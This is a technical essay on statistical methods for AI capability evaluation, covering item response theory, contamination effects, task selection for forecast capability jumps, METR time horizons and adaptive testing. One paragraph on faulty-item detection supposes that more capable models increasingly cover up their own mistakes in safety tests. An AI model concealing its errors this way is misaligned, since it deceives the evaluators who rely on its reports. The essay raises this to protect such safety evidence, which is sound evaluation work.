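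A leaked item breaks the assumption that items work the same way for every system, because it is easier for a model that has memorised it than for an equally able model that hasn't. Psychologists call this differential item functioning. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, measured it by comparing each model's accuracy on published questions with its accuracy on paraphrases of them. When other researchers had deliberately trained models on the test questions, the gap was about 19 percentage points larger than for the same models before that training. Among 47 public models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 generations, however, switching to paraphrases hardly changed the ranking, with a correlation of 0.997 between the two rankings.

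That is reassuring about leaderboards but much less so about release decisions. If every model has memorised a benchmark to a similar degree, all the scores rise and the order stays the same. But the developer's rule depends on whether one model solves 30 tasks out of 40, so a leak that raised every model's score by five tasks could change the decision without changing the order.

The setup can also change how hard an item is. *Measured or Real?* (2026) ran models on 2,365 easy science questions under 32 prompt configurations and tested how reliably a single configuration measured which questions were hard for a given model. Reliability ranged from 0.04 to 0.65, where 1 is perfect. The best results came from models with seven billion parameters, which are small by current standards, and stronger models may be more consistent. For agents, a textbook from the Stanford AIMS Lab notes that performance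 depends as much on the harness as on the model. Evaluators are then estimating the ability of the model and harness together, so changing the harness changes the system being tested.

The way evaluators record answers can affect ability estimates. Takayama and Shimizu used data on 22 models from two leaderboards, one that recorded whether each answer was right or wrong and one that recorded the probability a model gave to the right option. The right-or-wrong records tended to produce higher ability estimates for the same models on the same questions.

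### Few models and many items

Psychologists developed the standard methods for human exams, in which thousands of people might answer a few dozen questions. AI evaluators usually have many items and only a few models to answer them. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) fitted an item response theory (IRT) model to 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks, using responses from only 12 language models. Its estimates of each item's difficulty, discrimination and other properties had to come from 12 answers to that item and the structure the method imposed.

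Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested how much this matters. They used simulated data because the true difficulties are unknown in real data. They took item properties and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks, generated tables of passes and failures under three common IRT models, and checked how well four estimation methods recovered the true values across 18,000 conditions. Two of the methods were classical. Marginal maximum likelihood averages over an assumed distribution of abilities, and Markov chain Monte Carlo samples many plausible sets of values. The other two, variational inference (a faster approximation) and a neural network of the kind Zhou and colleagues use, were built for larger tables.

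The classical methods could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The scalable methods remained feasible, but with few models, or with abilities that didn't follow a bell curve, they could get both the item properties and the ranking of models wrong. Evaluators with many items and few models may therefore have to use the scalable methods even though having few models can make them unreliable. Jiang and colleagues would trust a fit only if there were enough models and diagnostic checks supported it.

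Adding items doesn't make up for having too few models. In Takayama and Shimizu's simulations, the error in ability shrank with the square root of the number of items, while the error in item properties shrank with the square root of the number of models. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) found the same pattern. Rerunning a model on the same items can average out some noise, but it doesn't count as testing another model.

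Any method can handle the developer's 40 tasks, but the developer has too few models. Suppose it has 30 unrelated models in January, with abilities spread around 0 in a bell curve. Even if it knew their abilities and the discrimination of each task exactly, the standard error for the difficulty of a task with b = 0 would be about 0.29. For a task with b = 3, it would be about 0.77, and on average fewer than one of the 30 models would solve the task. The January data therefore give the least precise difficulty estimates for the hardest tasks, which would be the most useful in September.

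The shape of the ability distribution also matters. If a cohort consists of a weak cluster and a strong cluster with nothing between them, every item whose difficulty falls in the gap produces much the same pattern, in which the weak models fail and the strong ones pass. The data can't show where in the gap an item's difficulty lies. They also can't set an upper limit on its discrimination, because a steeper curve always fits a perfect split a little better. Adding one very strong new model to an old cohort creates this kind of gap.

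Many models are also closely related. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) used 1,000 entries from a public leaderboard, which contained 869 distinct models and only 50 combinations of base family and size. Hardy and colleagues point out that including variants of one base model makes estimates look more precise than they are. Land and Bikel chose their 114 models so that no two had very similar patterns of answers, but still warn that the effective number of models is below 114.

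A useful check is to split the models into two halves and fit each half separately. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did this with a cohort of up to 192 models, picking the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half and looking at the same items in the other. With an ordinary fit, those items kept only 28% of their discrimination on one benchmark and 38% on another, because items at the top of such a list are partly there by luck. Information depends on the square of discrimination, so an evaluator who relied on the first half's estimates would overstate the information from these items more than tenfold on the first benchmark. Adding a prior, an assumption built into the fit that pulls extreme values towards ordinary ones, raised the two figures to 68% and 76%. Such a prior is probably worth using in any AI evaluation with fewer than a few hundred models.

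Some results look more encouraging. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* split its 1,000 entries into two random halves, and the difficulties estimated from the halves had a correlation of 0.992, though both halves drew on the same 50 combinations. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) found that leaving out any one of its 12 models hardly changed the estimated difficulties, but this is a mild test because each new fit shares 11 models with the original. Both results also concern difficulty, which is generally easier to estimate than discrimination. Such checks show that the estimates are stable for models like those in the cohort. This gives some reason to trust them for the next minor release, but little reason to trust them after a jump in capability.

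### Using the models to check the items

Evaluators can also use the method to find faulty items. Stronger systems pass a sound item more often than weaker ones do. If they pass an item less often, its official answer or grader may be wrong.

Land and Bikel looked for this pattern in seven benchmarks. They used a four-parameter model, which adds an upper limit d, the chance that even an arbitrarily strong system will match the official answer:

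P = c + (d - c)/(1 + exp(-a(θ - b)))

For a sound item, d should be close to 1. Each item was fitted twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once at 0, to see which curve better explained the responses. With d at 0, the curve can fall as ability rises. If that curve fits better, stronger models are giving the official answer less often, and the item goes on a list for review.

The method flagged 874 of the 19,164 fitted items. GPT-5.4 judged 95% of the 200 most suspicious to be mislabelled, after reviewing arguments from several strong models for and against each official answer. Items it judged to be a matter of taste were not counted. This check isn't fully independent of the method, since both rely on the output of strong models. A much simpler rule, which counts how often the ten best models' answers differ from the official one, reached 91.5%, so most of the benefit comes from looking at the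 responses at all.

This technique also needs a reasonable number of models. When it used all 114 models, 98% of the top 100 flagged items were mislabelled. This fell to 90% with 29 models and 71% with seven, which was slightly worse than the simple rule. The developer with 30 models could use the technique, but it could also just read all 40 of its tasks.

Faulty items do the most harm when models are strong, because a few wrong answer keys can then account for most of the remaining failures. Truong and colleagues cite a case from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in which DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-last to second once the invalid questions were dealt with. If two of the developer's 40 tasks have broken graders, a model that can do all 40 will score 38, and the evaluators may think the suite can still measure improvement.

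A flagged item is not necessarily faulty, however. Land and Bikel's method flagged six questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that experts wrote and checked. Weak models seem to have guessed on these, while stronger ones converged on a plausible wrong answer. A bad answer key could produce the same responses, so Land and Bikel treat their list as a queue for human review.

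The same confusion could be dangerous in safety testing. Suppose an item checks whether a model admits to a mistake, and more capable models cover up the mistake more often. The pass rate falls as capability rises, just as it would with a faulty item. A team that automatically deleted every item the method flagged would lose its best evidence of a risk that grows with capability.

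## Choosing items for models stronger than any yet tested

Evaluators can use the information formula to pick the best tasks for a model of known ability. But in January the developer can only pick tasks based on a forecast of the September model's ability. It also can't measure the difficulty of the tasks it most needs, because no existing model can do them.

### Designing for a forecast

Statisticians met the same problem in experiments on drugs and poisons. The most informative dose affects about half the subjects, but nobody knows which dose that is until the experiment is over. Optimal experimental design is the field that deals with such choices. Its results carry over to AI evaluation because a standard model of how subjects respond to a dose has the same mathematical form as the two-parameter model. A design is locally optimal if it is best for a single guessed value. For example,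 forty tasks at difficulty 0 are locally optimal for a model at ability 0.

Two other criteria don't rely on a single guess. Bayesian design gives each possible ability a probability and minimises the average error. Minimax design minimises the largest error across a range of abilities.

Suppose a developer is choosing 40 tasks, and every available task has a discrimination of 1.5 and a difficulty of either 0 or 3. The developer thinks there is a 10% chance that the September model will be at ability 3, and otherwise expects it to be at 0. Choosing 31 tasks at difficulty 0 and nine at difficulty 3 then gives the smallest average squared standard error. Even an equal split does better on average than 40 tasks at difficulty 0 if the chance of a jump to ability 3 is above about 4%. The equal split is the minimax design for these two abilities, whatever their probabilities.

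The Bayesian answer depends on what the developer averages. If the developer maximised average information instead of minimising average squared error, it would choose 40 easy tasks, because extra precision about the likely model would make up for knowing almost nothing about the strong one. Squared error is a better criterion for a safety decision, because knowing a weak model's ability very precisely doesn't help anyone decide about a strong model.

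Minimax design doesn't require probabilities, but it does require an upper limit on the range of abilities. A developer that prepared for every ability up to 10 would devote most of its tasks to models that nobody expects by September.

Forecasts of AI capability can look wrong within weeks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisited a forecast from 14 January about time horizons. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs to do software tasks that the model completes half the time. The longest horizon was then about five hours, and Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a 60% chance of between about 15 and 40. Claude Opus 4.6 then reached an estimated 12 hours, and by 5 March Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative.

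The estimate for Opus 4.6 had a wide 95% confidence interval, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the suite contained few tasks hard enough for it. Allowing for the different confidence levels, the estimate was roughly as uncertain as Cotra's forecast for a model almost a year away. A developer therefore needs hard tasks to measure its current model as well as to prepare for a jump in capabilities.

### Splitting the 40 tasks

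The table compares four ways to choose 40 tasks, each with a discrimination of 1.5. It gives the standard error of the ability estimate for models at four ability levels.

| Difficulty of the 40 tasks | Ability 0 | Ability 1.5 | Ability 3 | Ability 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All at 0 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 1.01 | 2.12 |
| 20 at 0 and 20 at 3 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| All at 1.5 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.70 |
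| Ten each at 0, 1, 2 and 3 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.46 |

The simplest hedge, shown in the second row, is to use 20 hard tasks and 20 easy ones. For a model at ability 3, each hard task provides 0.5625 units of information and each easy task 0.0244, for a total of 11.74. The standard error is 1/√11.74 = 0.29. With only its old tasks, the developer would need about 480 to measure that model as precisely.

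If no jump comes, the hedge makes the standard error 0.29 instead of 0.21, or 38% larger. The hard tasks add almost no precision, so the developer builds 40 tasks but gets the precision of about 21. It would need about 77 tasks, split the same way, to get back to 0.21. This loss matters if each task takes a specialist several days to build, but it's much smaller than the loss from having no hard tasks when a jump does come.

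The hedge is weakest for models halfway between its two groups of tasks, where every task is 1.5 units too easy or too hard and the hedge does no better than the original suite. Spreading the tasks over four levels removes most of this loss of precision, and the largest standard error between abilities 0 and 3 falls from 0.36 to 0.31. However, the spread suite measures models beyond the forecast less precisely than the hedge does, because fewer of its tasks are at the top level.

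A new mix of tasks also needs a new pass rule. On the original 40 tasks, the threshold of 30 corresponds to an ability of about 0.73. A model of that ability would solve only about 16 tasks on the split suite, so the developer should convert the threshold in January, or state it as an ability level from the start.

The difficulty of the tasks should depend on the decisions the results will inform, as well as on the forecast. If the developer only wants to know whether a model's ability is above 0.73, it needs few hard tasks, because a much stronger model will pass the easy ones and clearly exceed that threshold. It needs hard tasks if a second decision, such as whether vetting customers is still enough, depends on a higher level. A good set therefore has many tasks near each ability level at which a decision would change, as long as models have a reasonable chance of reaching that level under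 the forecast.

### Tasks that no model can do

All this assumes the developer can recognise a task with a difficulty of 3. Suppose all 30 of its January models fail a new task. All 30 would fail a task of difficulty 2 about 5% of the time, so the new task is probably harder than that, but the developer can't tell from the failures how much harder, or whether the grader is broken.

How much this matters depends on the kind of mistake. If the 20 hard tasks actually have difficulty 4, the standard error for a model at ability 3 rises from 0.29 to 0.37. If their difficulties are spread evenly between 1 and 5, it is also about 0.37. But if they are all at 6, it goes back to 1.01, because a task that is three units too hard is as uninformative as one that is three units too easy. The developer can therefore tolerate a lot of random error in its guesses, but not a large error that affects all the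 hard tasks in the same direction.

Choosing items for stronger models requires evidence other than model results about the difficulty of tasks that no model can do. Three candidates are the time people take, expert judgement and the text of the task.

### Human completion time

METR bases its time horizons on the first of these. It models the chance that an AI system completes a task as

P = 1/(1 + exp(-β(log h - log t)))

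where t is the time a person needs, h is the system's time horizon, and β is the steepness of the curve. This closely resembles the two-parameter model, with log t as the difficulty and log h as the ability, except that the steepness belongs to the system and not to the task. Its great advantage here is that people can often complete tasks that no AI system can yet do, so evaluators can measure t before the jump.

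In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested how well the time a task takes humans tracks its difficulty for AI. They estimated the difficulty of 228 software tasks from METR's data on which of 26 AI systems completed each one, then fitted a flexible curve between difficulty and human time. METR's formula requires difficulty to rise by the same amount each time human time doubles. This was roughly true over the whole range, and human time predicted difficulty well, but the curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

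The flexible curve also predicted results on unseen task families better than a straight line did, on all 12 measures that Nguyen and Fithian used. Much of the improvement came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, as one would expect if the flat stretch is real.

An evaluator who chose tasks of 2, 4, 8, 15 and 30 minutes a few years ago would have expected each to be clearly harder than the last. For AI systems, they would have been almost equally difficult, but nobody could have known this until some systems passed some of the tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the relation between task length and difficulty must stay roughly linear beyond the present tasks, which take up to 30 hours. The next range of lengths over which difficulty barely changes or rises sharply could be the one an evaluator has to choose from now.

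Individual tasks are even less predictable. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, points out that tasks of the same length vary a lot in how hard they are for AI systems. This variation matters less when averaged over many tasks, but there are often few tasks at the upper end. According to shash42 (2025), in *How to game the METR plot*, only 14 of METR's tasks were between one and four hours long, the range that the best models had reached in 2025.

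A few tasks can determine a model's result. When METR (2026) left out the public tasks in its suite, the time horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most other models' horizons changed by 5 to 10%. The difference came almost entirely from a handful of AI research problems that Opus 4.6 was particularly good at. METR asked Anthropic whether it had trained on the public tasks, and Anthropic said it had not.

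In the same analysis, METR found that models occasionally fail very easy tasks for reasons that have little to do with ability, and that these failures can distort horizon estimates. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, because the fitted curve became steeper and its midpoint moved towards shorter tasks. A developer with a suite split between easy and hard tasks could get similar distortions if it fits a separate steepness for each model. Using a single steepness for all models is probably safer, since METR found that this gave the best predictions on unseen families of tasks.

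### Errors in the human times

The human times are uncertain. METR usually takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts. It estimates that 80% of single attempts are within about a factor of three of the task's true length. If the errors are independent, averaging four attempts narrows this to a factor of about 1.6.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis with the human times treated as uncertain. This widened the confidence intervals for the horizons by 14%. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, since a task that some people give up on is harder than the successful times suggest. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

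For choosing tasks, an error that changes every estimated task length by the same factor is fairly harmless. If every task really takes twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon is also twice as long, and a task that looked three doublings beyond the best model still is. An error factor that grows with task length is much worse, because it changes how far the hard tasks are from today's models.

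Such an error is plausible in both directions. METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people, which would make the long tasks look too short. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test this but thinks it could change the doubling time. METR expects that it has overestimated the length of most of its longest tasks, because the most extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. The two errors might partly cancel, but the developer can't count on it.

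### Expert judgement

METR had no valid human completion time for 29% of the 228 tasks, sometimes because nobody who tried had succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead. These estimates look surprisingly good. When METR compared such estimates with measured times, 80% were within a factor of four, slightly worse than the factor of three for one timed attempt. An estimate also costs far less than paying an engineer to work for 20 hours.

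But METR could make this comparison only for tasks that someone had completed. Evaluators have to rely on experts for tasks that nobody who tried them has completed, and experts may estimate those less accurately. The estimates are also of human time, which is an imperfect guide to how hard a task is for AI systems. An expert who correctly estimated three minutes for one task and 25 for another would still have been wrong to conclude that the second was much harder for AI systems.

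Experts are probably more useful for sorting tasks into broad groups than for rating each one's difficulty precisely. For the developer's cyber tasks, a specialist could say which ones require an attacker to combine several weaknesses and which need only one. The specialist could also solve some of the tasks that no model passes, which would at least rule out a broken grader as the reason models fail them.

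### Difficulty from the text

Timing people and consulting experts is slow, so researchers have tried to predict a question's difficulty from its text, an idea that comes from human testing. Yancey, Runge and colleagues (2024) describe such a method for the Duolingo English Test, where it cut the trial periods for new questions to a tenth of their length. Duolingo still tries the questions on people, and next year's learners will probably resemble this year's.

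Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, applied the idea to AI systems. They trained one model to predict a question's difficulty from its content, then a second to write questions of a requested difficulty. The second model seems to be what the developer needs, since the developer could ask it for tasks at difficulty 3.

Truong and colleagues estimated the question difficulties used in this work by fitting a Rasch model to answers from 183 language models on over 78,000 questions. Given one correct and one incorrect answer from data it had not seen, the Rasch model assigned the correct one a higher probability of being correct about 83% of the time. That is a good fit, but the unseen data came from the same collection of questions and models. A predictor trained on these difficulties has no reliable examples of questions too hard for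 the strongest of the 183 models, so its prediction would be an extrapolation if the developer asked for such a task.

Shang, Tang and He (2026), in *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions*, tested a harder kind of prediction. They used 11 of the same question collections, such as mathematics or factual recall, which they call scenarios. Their method converts each question's text into a list of numbers and learns how those numbers relate to several separate abilities of each model. They trained it on one scenario and tested it on unseen questions from that scenario and the others.

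The method can rank models on a given question, or rank questions by difficulty for a given model. It did both well within a scenario. In a new scenario it could still rank models to some extent, but its ranking of questions was much closer to chance. Shang and colleagues report the 90th percentile over models, so for most models the ranking was no better than the reported figures.

To choose hard tasks, a developer has to rank tasks by difficulty. The results suggest that a task's text can help with this if the developer already has many cyber tasks of known difficulty and wants to rank a few more of the same type. The text helps little with a new type of task, and a capability jump often makes new types relevant. Newer language models may predict difficulty better than the older text representations in this study, but a developer should check this on its own tasks before relying on them.

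### Items chosen on weak models and tested on strong ones

A direct way to test a selection method is to choose items using weak models and see how well they work for strong ones. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, did this with seven benchmarks from a public leaderboard. Each method used data from 30 models to choose 10% of a benchmark's questions, then predicted other models' scores on the whole benchmark from their answers to those questions. In the ordinary test, the 30 models and the other models covered the same range of performance. In the two harder tests, the 30 came from the bottom 70% or bottom 50% of models, and the others came from the top 30%.

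The table gives the typical prediction error, as a root mean square in percentage points.

| Method | Same range | Chosen on bottom 70% | Chosen on bottom 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| mRMR with kernel regression | 1.9 | 8.6 | 11.4 |
| Best of 10,000 random sets, with kernel regression | 2.3 | 8.5 | 11.2 |
| Anchor Points | 4.9 | 10.1 | 11.7 |
| IRT combined with clustering | 2.4 | 4.1 | 4.3 |
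| One random set, simple average | 3.5 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| AIPW | 3.0 | 3.5 | 3.6 |

The first method, mRMR, selects questions that are closely related to the total score but overlap little with each other. It did best when the models were alike, with about half the error of a random set. But when the questions were chosen using only the weaker half of models, the error on the strongest models was three times that of a random set. mRMR also put 24% of pairs of strong models in the wrong order, against 12% for the random set. Anchor Points, which groups similar questions and takes one from each group, had about the same error as mRMR but put only about 16% of pairs in the wrong order.

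The new models seem to have caused trouble because they were stronger, not simply because they were unfamiliar. When Bowyer and colleagues held out a whole family of models, such as all those from one developer, mRMR's error hardly changed.

mRMR's error was large partly because it favours questions of medium difficulty for the models it has seen, and a much stronger model passes nearly all of them. But the choice of questions can't be the whole explanation, because the method in the second row starts from random sets and its error was almost as large. That method differs from the simple random method mainly in keeping the set that gave the best predictions for weaker models, and in learning a prediction rule from those models. The rule probably caused much of the error. A developer could therefore choose its tasks well and still go wrong by interpreting the results with a formula fitted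 to earlier models.

Only augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW) had a smaller error than the simple random set, and their confidence intervals overlapped. Bowyer and colleagues took the method from earlier work by Guanhua Zhang, Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt, who proposed it for predicting the scores of stronger models.

AIPW starts with a random set of questions and corrects for the luck of the draw. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and the new model answers a random 100 of them, getting 70% right. The evaluators use those 100 answers to learn how the new model's results relate to the older models' results on the same questions. They then predict the new model's results on all 1,000 questions. If the predictions average 71% for the 100 questions it answered and 66% for the other 900, the sample was probably about five points too easy. The estimate is

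70 + 0.9 × (66 - 71) = 65.5%

where 0.9 is the share of questions that the model has not answered.

The correction uses only the difference between two averages of predictions. If the predictions are ten points too low everywhere, the error cancels. If the older models' results are useless for predicting the new one's, the two averages are about the same and the estimate stays close to the simple 70%. The method also learns from the new model's own answers, so it doesn't depend on strong models behaving like weak ones. But it can't distinguish between questions that all the older models failed, because their results on those questions are identical, so it adds little to a simple random sample on the hardest part of a benchmark.

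These experiments are less demanding than a real capability jump. The strongest 30% of models on a leaderboard still fail many of its questions, so a random set contains some that are hard enough for them. If the September model can do every task in the developer's bank, it will get the maximum score on any random set too. Random selection protects against tuning the suite to old models, but it doesn't help if the whole bank is too easy.

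### A random draw from bands of difficulty

The developer can get some of both benefits by drawing tasks at random within bands of difficulty. Suppose it has a bank of 200 candidate tasks in January. It sorts them into four bands with target difficulties of about 0, 1, 2 and 3. It can estimate difficulty from model results for tasks that some models pass, but for the rest it has to use human completion times and a specialist's judgement. It then draws ten tasks at random from each band.

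This approach needs only a rough idea of difficulty. If the tasks in the top band turn out to have difficulty 6, the standard error for a model at ability 3 is 0.45, compared with 1.01 under the simpler hedge, in which half the tasks are in the misjudged group. The developer can also estimate the pass rate on the whole bank without relying on difficulty estimates, by weighting each band's pass rate by the number of tasks in the band. That estimate is imprecise with only ten tasks per band, but the developer can use it to check the ability estimate.

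Existing methods that spread items over a range of abilities usually don't go high enough to cover stronger models. Metabench, one of the IRT methods that Bowyer and colleagues describe, divides the range into bins and takes the most informative question for each. But the bins cover only the abilities of models that have already taken the test. The developer has to add at least one bin above its best model, even though it can describe that bin only roughly.

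Bowyer and colleagues didn't test a draw of this kind, so the case for it rests on the arithmetic and on how well random sets performed with stronger models. The draw also works only if the forecast is roughly right. For a model at ability 6, the standard error would be about 1.8 even if the developer had judged every band correctly, and the developer would need harder tasks that it had sealed in advance.

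## Adaptive testing

A random draw from bands of difficulty gives every model the same mix of tasks, so a very strong model gets many tasks it is almost certain to pass, and a weak one gets many it is almost certain to fail. Adaptive testing avoids much of this waste by matching the tasks to the model during the test. The developer still needs hard tasks in its bank, but it doesn't have to decide in January how many of them the September model should take.

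### The algorithm

Adaptive testing requires a calibrated item bank, in which evaluators have already estimated each item's difficulty and discrimination.

1. The evaluators choose a starting estimate of the new model's ability. This is usually 0, the average of the systems used for calibration.
2. A program works out how much Fisher information each unused item would give at the current estimate, and picks the item that would give the most.
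3. The model attempts the item, and the grader records a pass or a failure.
4. The program updates the estimate, using all the responses so far.
5. The test stops if the standard error is small enough or the model has taken the maximum number of items. Otherwise the program goes back to step 2.

Evaluators can vary most of these steps. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) uses a coding agent's language model and harness to predict a starting estimate for the test, which should save a few items at the beginning. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) selects items by the price of running them as well as their information, and reports about a tenfold saving in tokens, the units of text that developers charge for. Evaluators can also stop after a fixed number of items, which makes the cost predictable, but the precision then differs between models.

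The program picks each task, so nobody has to choose tasks in September after seeing what the model fails. Whoever builds the task bank and writes the selection rule can still influence the result.

### Four steps on a small bank

Suppose the bank has twelve tasks, two at each whole-number difficulty from -1 to 4, all with a discrimination of 1.5. The September model has an ability of about 3, but the evaluators don't know this and start at 0.

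They also need to assume which abilities are plausible, because after one pass and no failures the best-fitting ability is infinite. They use a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The usual standard deviation of 1 would pull a very strong model's estimate further towards those of the old models. After each response, they take the most probable ability as the new estimate.

| Step | Estimate before | Difficulty of the task | Result | Estimate after | Standard error after |
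| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Pass | 1.04 | 1.32 |
| 2 | 1.04 | 1 | Pass | 1.79 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 1.79 | 2 | Pass | 2.53 | 1.02 |
| 4 | 2.53 | 3 | Failure | 2.20 | 0.80 |

After the first pass, the most probable ability is the θ that solves

1.5 × (1 - P) = θ/4

where P is the chance that a model of ability θ passes the task. The left side is the upward pull of the pass, which is weaker if the model was likely to pass anyway. The right side is the pull of the bell curve back towards 0, and the 4 is the square of its standard deviation. At θ = 1.04, P is 0.83 and both sides equal 0.26.

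To choose the second task, the program compares the tasks left in the bank. At an estimated ability of 1.04, a task of difficulty 1 would give 0.56 units of information, one of difficulty 2 would give 0.35 and one of difficulty 3 would give 0.11, so the program picks one of difficulty 1. The failure in step 4 lowers the ability estimate to 2.20, and the next task would be the second one of difficulty 2.

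The test has moved from average tasks to hard ones in three responses. A model that failed the first task would have got an estimate of -1.04 and then a task of difficulty -1. The standard error is still large, at 0.80, and most of the remaining tasks would go toward reducing it.

### Running fewer tasks, but not building fewer

Suppose the developer's bank of 200 tasks has 50 each at difficulties 0, 1, 2 and 3. For a model at ability 3, an adaptive test of 40 tasks would have a standard error of roughly 0.23, compared with 0.31 for a test of ten random tasks from each difficulty. The random test would need about 75 tasks to match the adaptive test's standard error.

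Adaptive testing reduces the number of tasks evaluators run, but not the number the developer has to build. A developer with only 40 tasks would get the most information by running them all. An adaptive test needs many well-matched tasks at every level a model might reach, so the developer has to build many that any one model will never see. Adaptive testing is most attractive when a large task bank already exists and evaluators test new models often.

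The bank must also be calibrated, which is expensive for agents. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) gives a median cost of $3.26 per task for a set of 50 software tasks, and up to $32 with the most expensive model. At the median price, running 30 models on 200 tasks would cost almost $20,000. Each later adaptive test of 40 tasks would save about $520 over running the whole bank, so the savings would cover the calibration cost only after nearly 40 such tests.

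### Fluid Benchmarking

A model goes from knowing almost nothing to its final ability within one training run, so training is a good place to test whether adaptive selection can follow a large change in ability. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) did this in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, using a method they call Fluid Benchmarking. They calibrated six benchmarks on the results of 102 language models, then tested six other models, each at 61 to 94 points during training.

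In a simulated training run on HellaSwag, a benchmark about choosing the most sensible continuation of a short text, the most informative items were very easy at the start and very hard at the end. The items the program chose during a real model's training also became gradually harder. No fixed set of 50 items could have been the best throughout.

Hofmann and colleagues compared the method with two simpler ones that picked items at random. One reported the share of correct answers, and the other estimated ability with IRT. Comparing all three separates the benefit of the ability scale from the benefit of choosing items adaptively. The table gives the averages for 100 items per benchmark.

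| Method | Error in predicting a model's rank on a related benchmark | Fluctuation during training | Correlation between score and training progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random items, share correct | 16.9 | 19.8 | 0.64 |
| Random items, IRT ability | 10.6 | 17.8 | 0.71 |
| Fluid Benchmarking | 8.7 | 6.1 | 0.85 |

Most of the improvement in prediction came from the ability scale. With 500 items, adaptive selection lowered the error only from 8.4 to 8.3. It did much more to steady the scores, cutting their fluctuation to about a third. An evaluator checking whether a model has really changed between two tests would benefit mainly from the steadier scores.

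The method also did better than five published ways of choosing a fixed subset, though it predicted only very slightly better than one of them, metabench. It rarely chose faulty items, because a wrong answer key usually gives an item low discrimination. On one benchmark with known labelling errors, a test of 100 items contained 0.01 mislabelled items on average, compared with 0.75 for a random set.

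These models probably stayed mostly within the ability range of the 102 calibration models. The study therefore shows that adaptive selection works for large changes within a calibrated range, but not that it works for a model stronger than any in the calibration.

### ATLAS

*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (ICML 2026) presents ATLAS, a similar method for finished models. ATLAS picks each item at random from the five most informative ones instead of always taking the best. It gives each model at least 30 items and stops when the standard error is low enough or the model has received 500.

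For HellaSwag, the bank had 5,600 items calibrated on 3,467 models. The researchers tested 386 other models and compared each ability estimate with the one from the whole bank. ATLAS had a target standard error of 0.1, while the other methods used fixed sets of items.

| Method | Items | Mean error on the ability scale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ATLAS | 41 | 0.157 |
| TinyBenchmarks | 97 | 0.198 |
| Random | 100 | 0.240 |
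| MetaBench, primary set | 93 | 0.514 |
| MetaBench, secondary set | 58 | 1.570 |

ATLAS has less of an advantage on GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, than on HellaSwag. Its 70 items gave the same error as 100 random ones, 0.150, while a MetaBench set of 249 items reached 0.096. The advantage also shrinks when evaluators want to estimate the share of correct answers on the whole benchmark. On HellaSwag, ATLAS was off by 2.0 percentage points and the random set by 2.4. On GSM8K, ATLAS did worse than the random set, with an error of 3.9 points against 2.6. A developer who sets the pass mark as a number of solved tasks would therefore gain much less from ATLAS than one who sets it as an ability level.

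A standard error of 0.1 implies an average error of about 0.08, so the error of 0.157 is about twice what one would expect. Much of the difference came from using one formula to estimate ability in the adaptive test and another for the whole bank. When the researchers used the same formula for both, the error fell to 0.087 on HellaSwag but was still about 0.14 on GSM8K and another benchmark, WinoGrande. A stopping rule can therefore end a test before the ability estimate is as precise as the program reports, so an evaluator should probably aim for a smaller standard error than the decision requires.

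### A production agent over 52 days

Both studies used public benchmarks and many different models, but developers more often need to test successive versions of one system. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) studied this case with an agent at Meta that answers questions about data and has tens of thousands of monthly users. Its developers regularly test it on 519 questions, which takes about three hours.

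She and Lin had the results of 574 runs over 52 days. They used the 287 runs from the first 28 days to calibrate the questions, and the 287 runs from the remaining days to see how well a partial test would have predicted the pass rate on the whole benchmark. They compared four main approaches:

- Random sampling took questions at random and reported the pass rate on them.
- Caching reused the recent result for any question that had almost always passed or almost always failed, and ran the rest.
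- Fixed subsets used the same questions for every run. In the version that did best overall, She and Lin sorted the questions by difficulty, divided them into equal groups and took the middle question from each.
- Adaptive testing chose each question from the responses so far. One version assumed a single ability, and the other allowed several.

The adaptive versions chose informative questions rather than representative ones, so their raw pass rates would have been misleading. She and Lin instead combined the observed results with the model's predicted chance of passing each question it had not attempted. The best fixed subsets used a similar correction. The table shows the average error in percentage points.

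| Questions run | Random | Fixed, spread by difficulty | Adaptive, one ability | Adaptive, several abilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10.48 | 7.57 | 10.94 | 5.07 |
| 50 | 4.41 | 3.28 | 6.46 | 2.81 |
| 100 | 2.94 | 2.65 | 2.92 | 1.97 |
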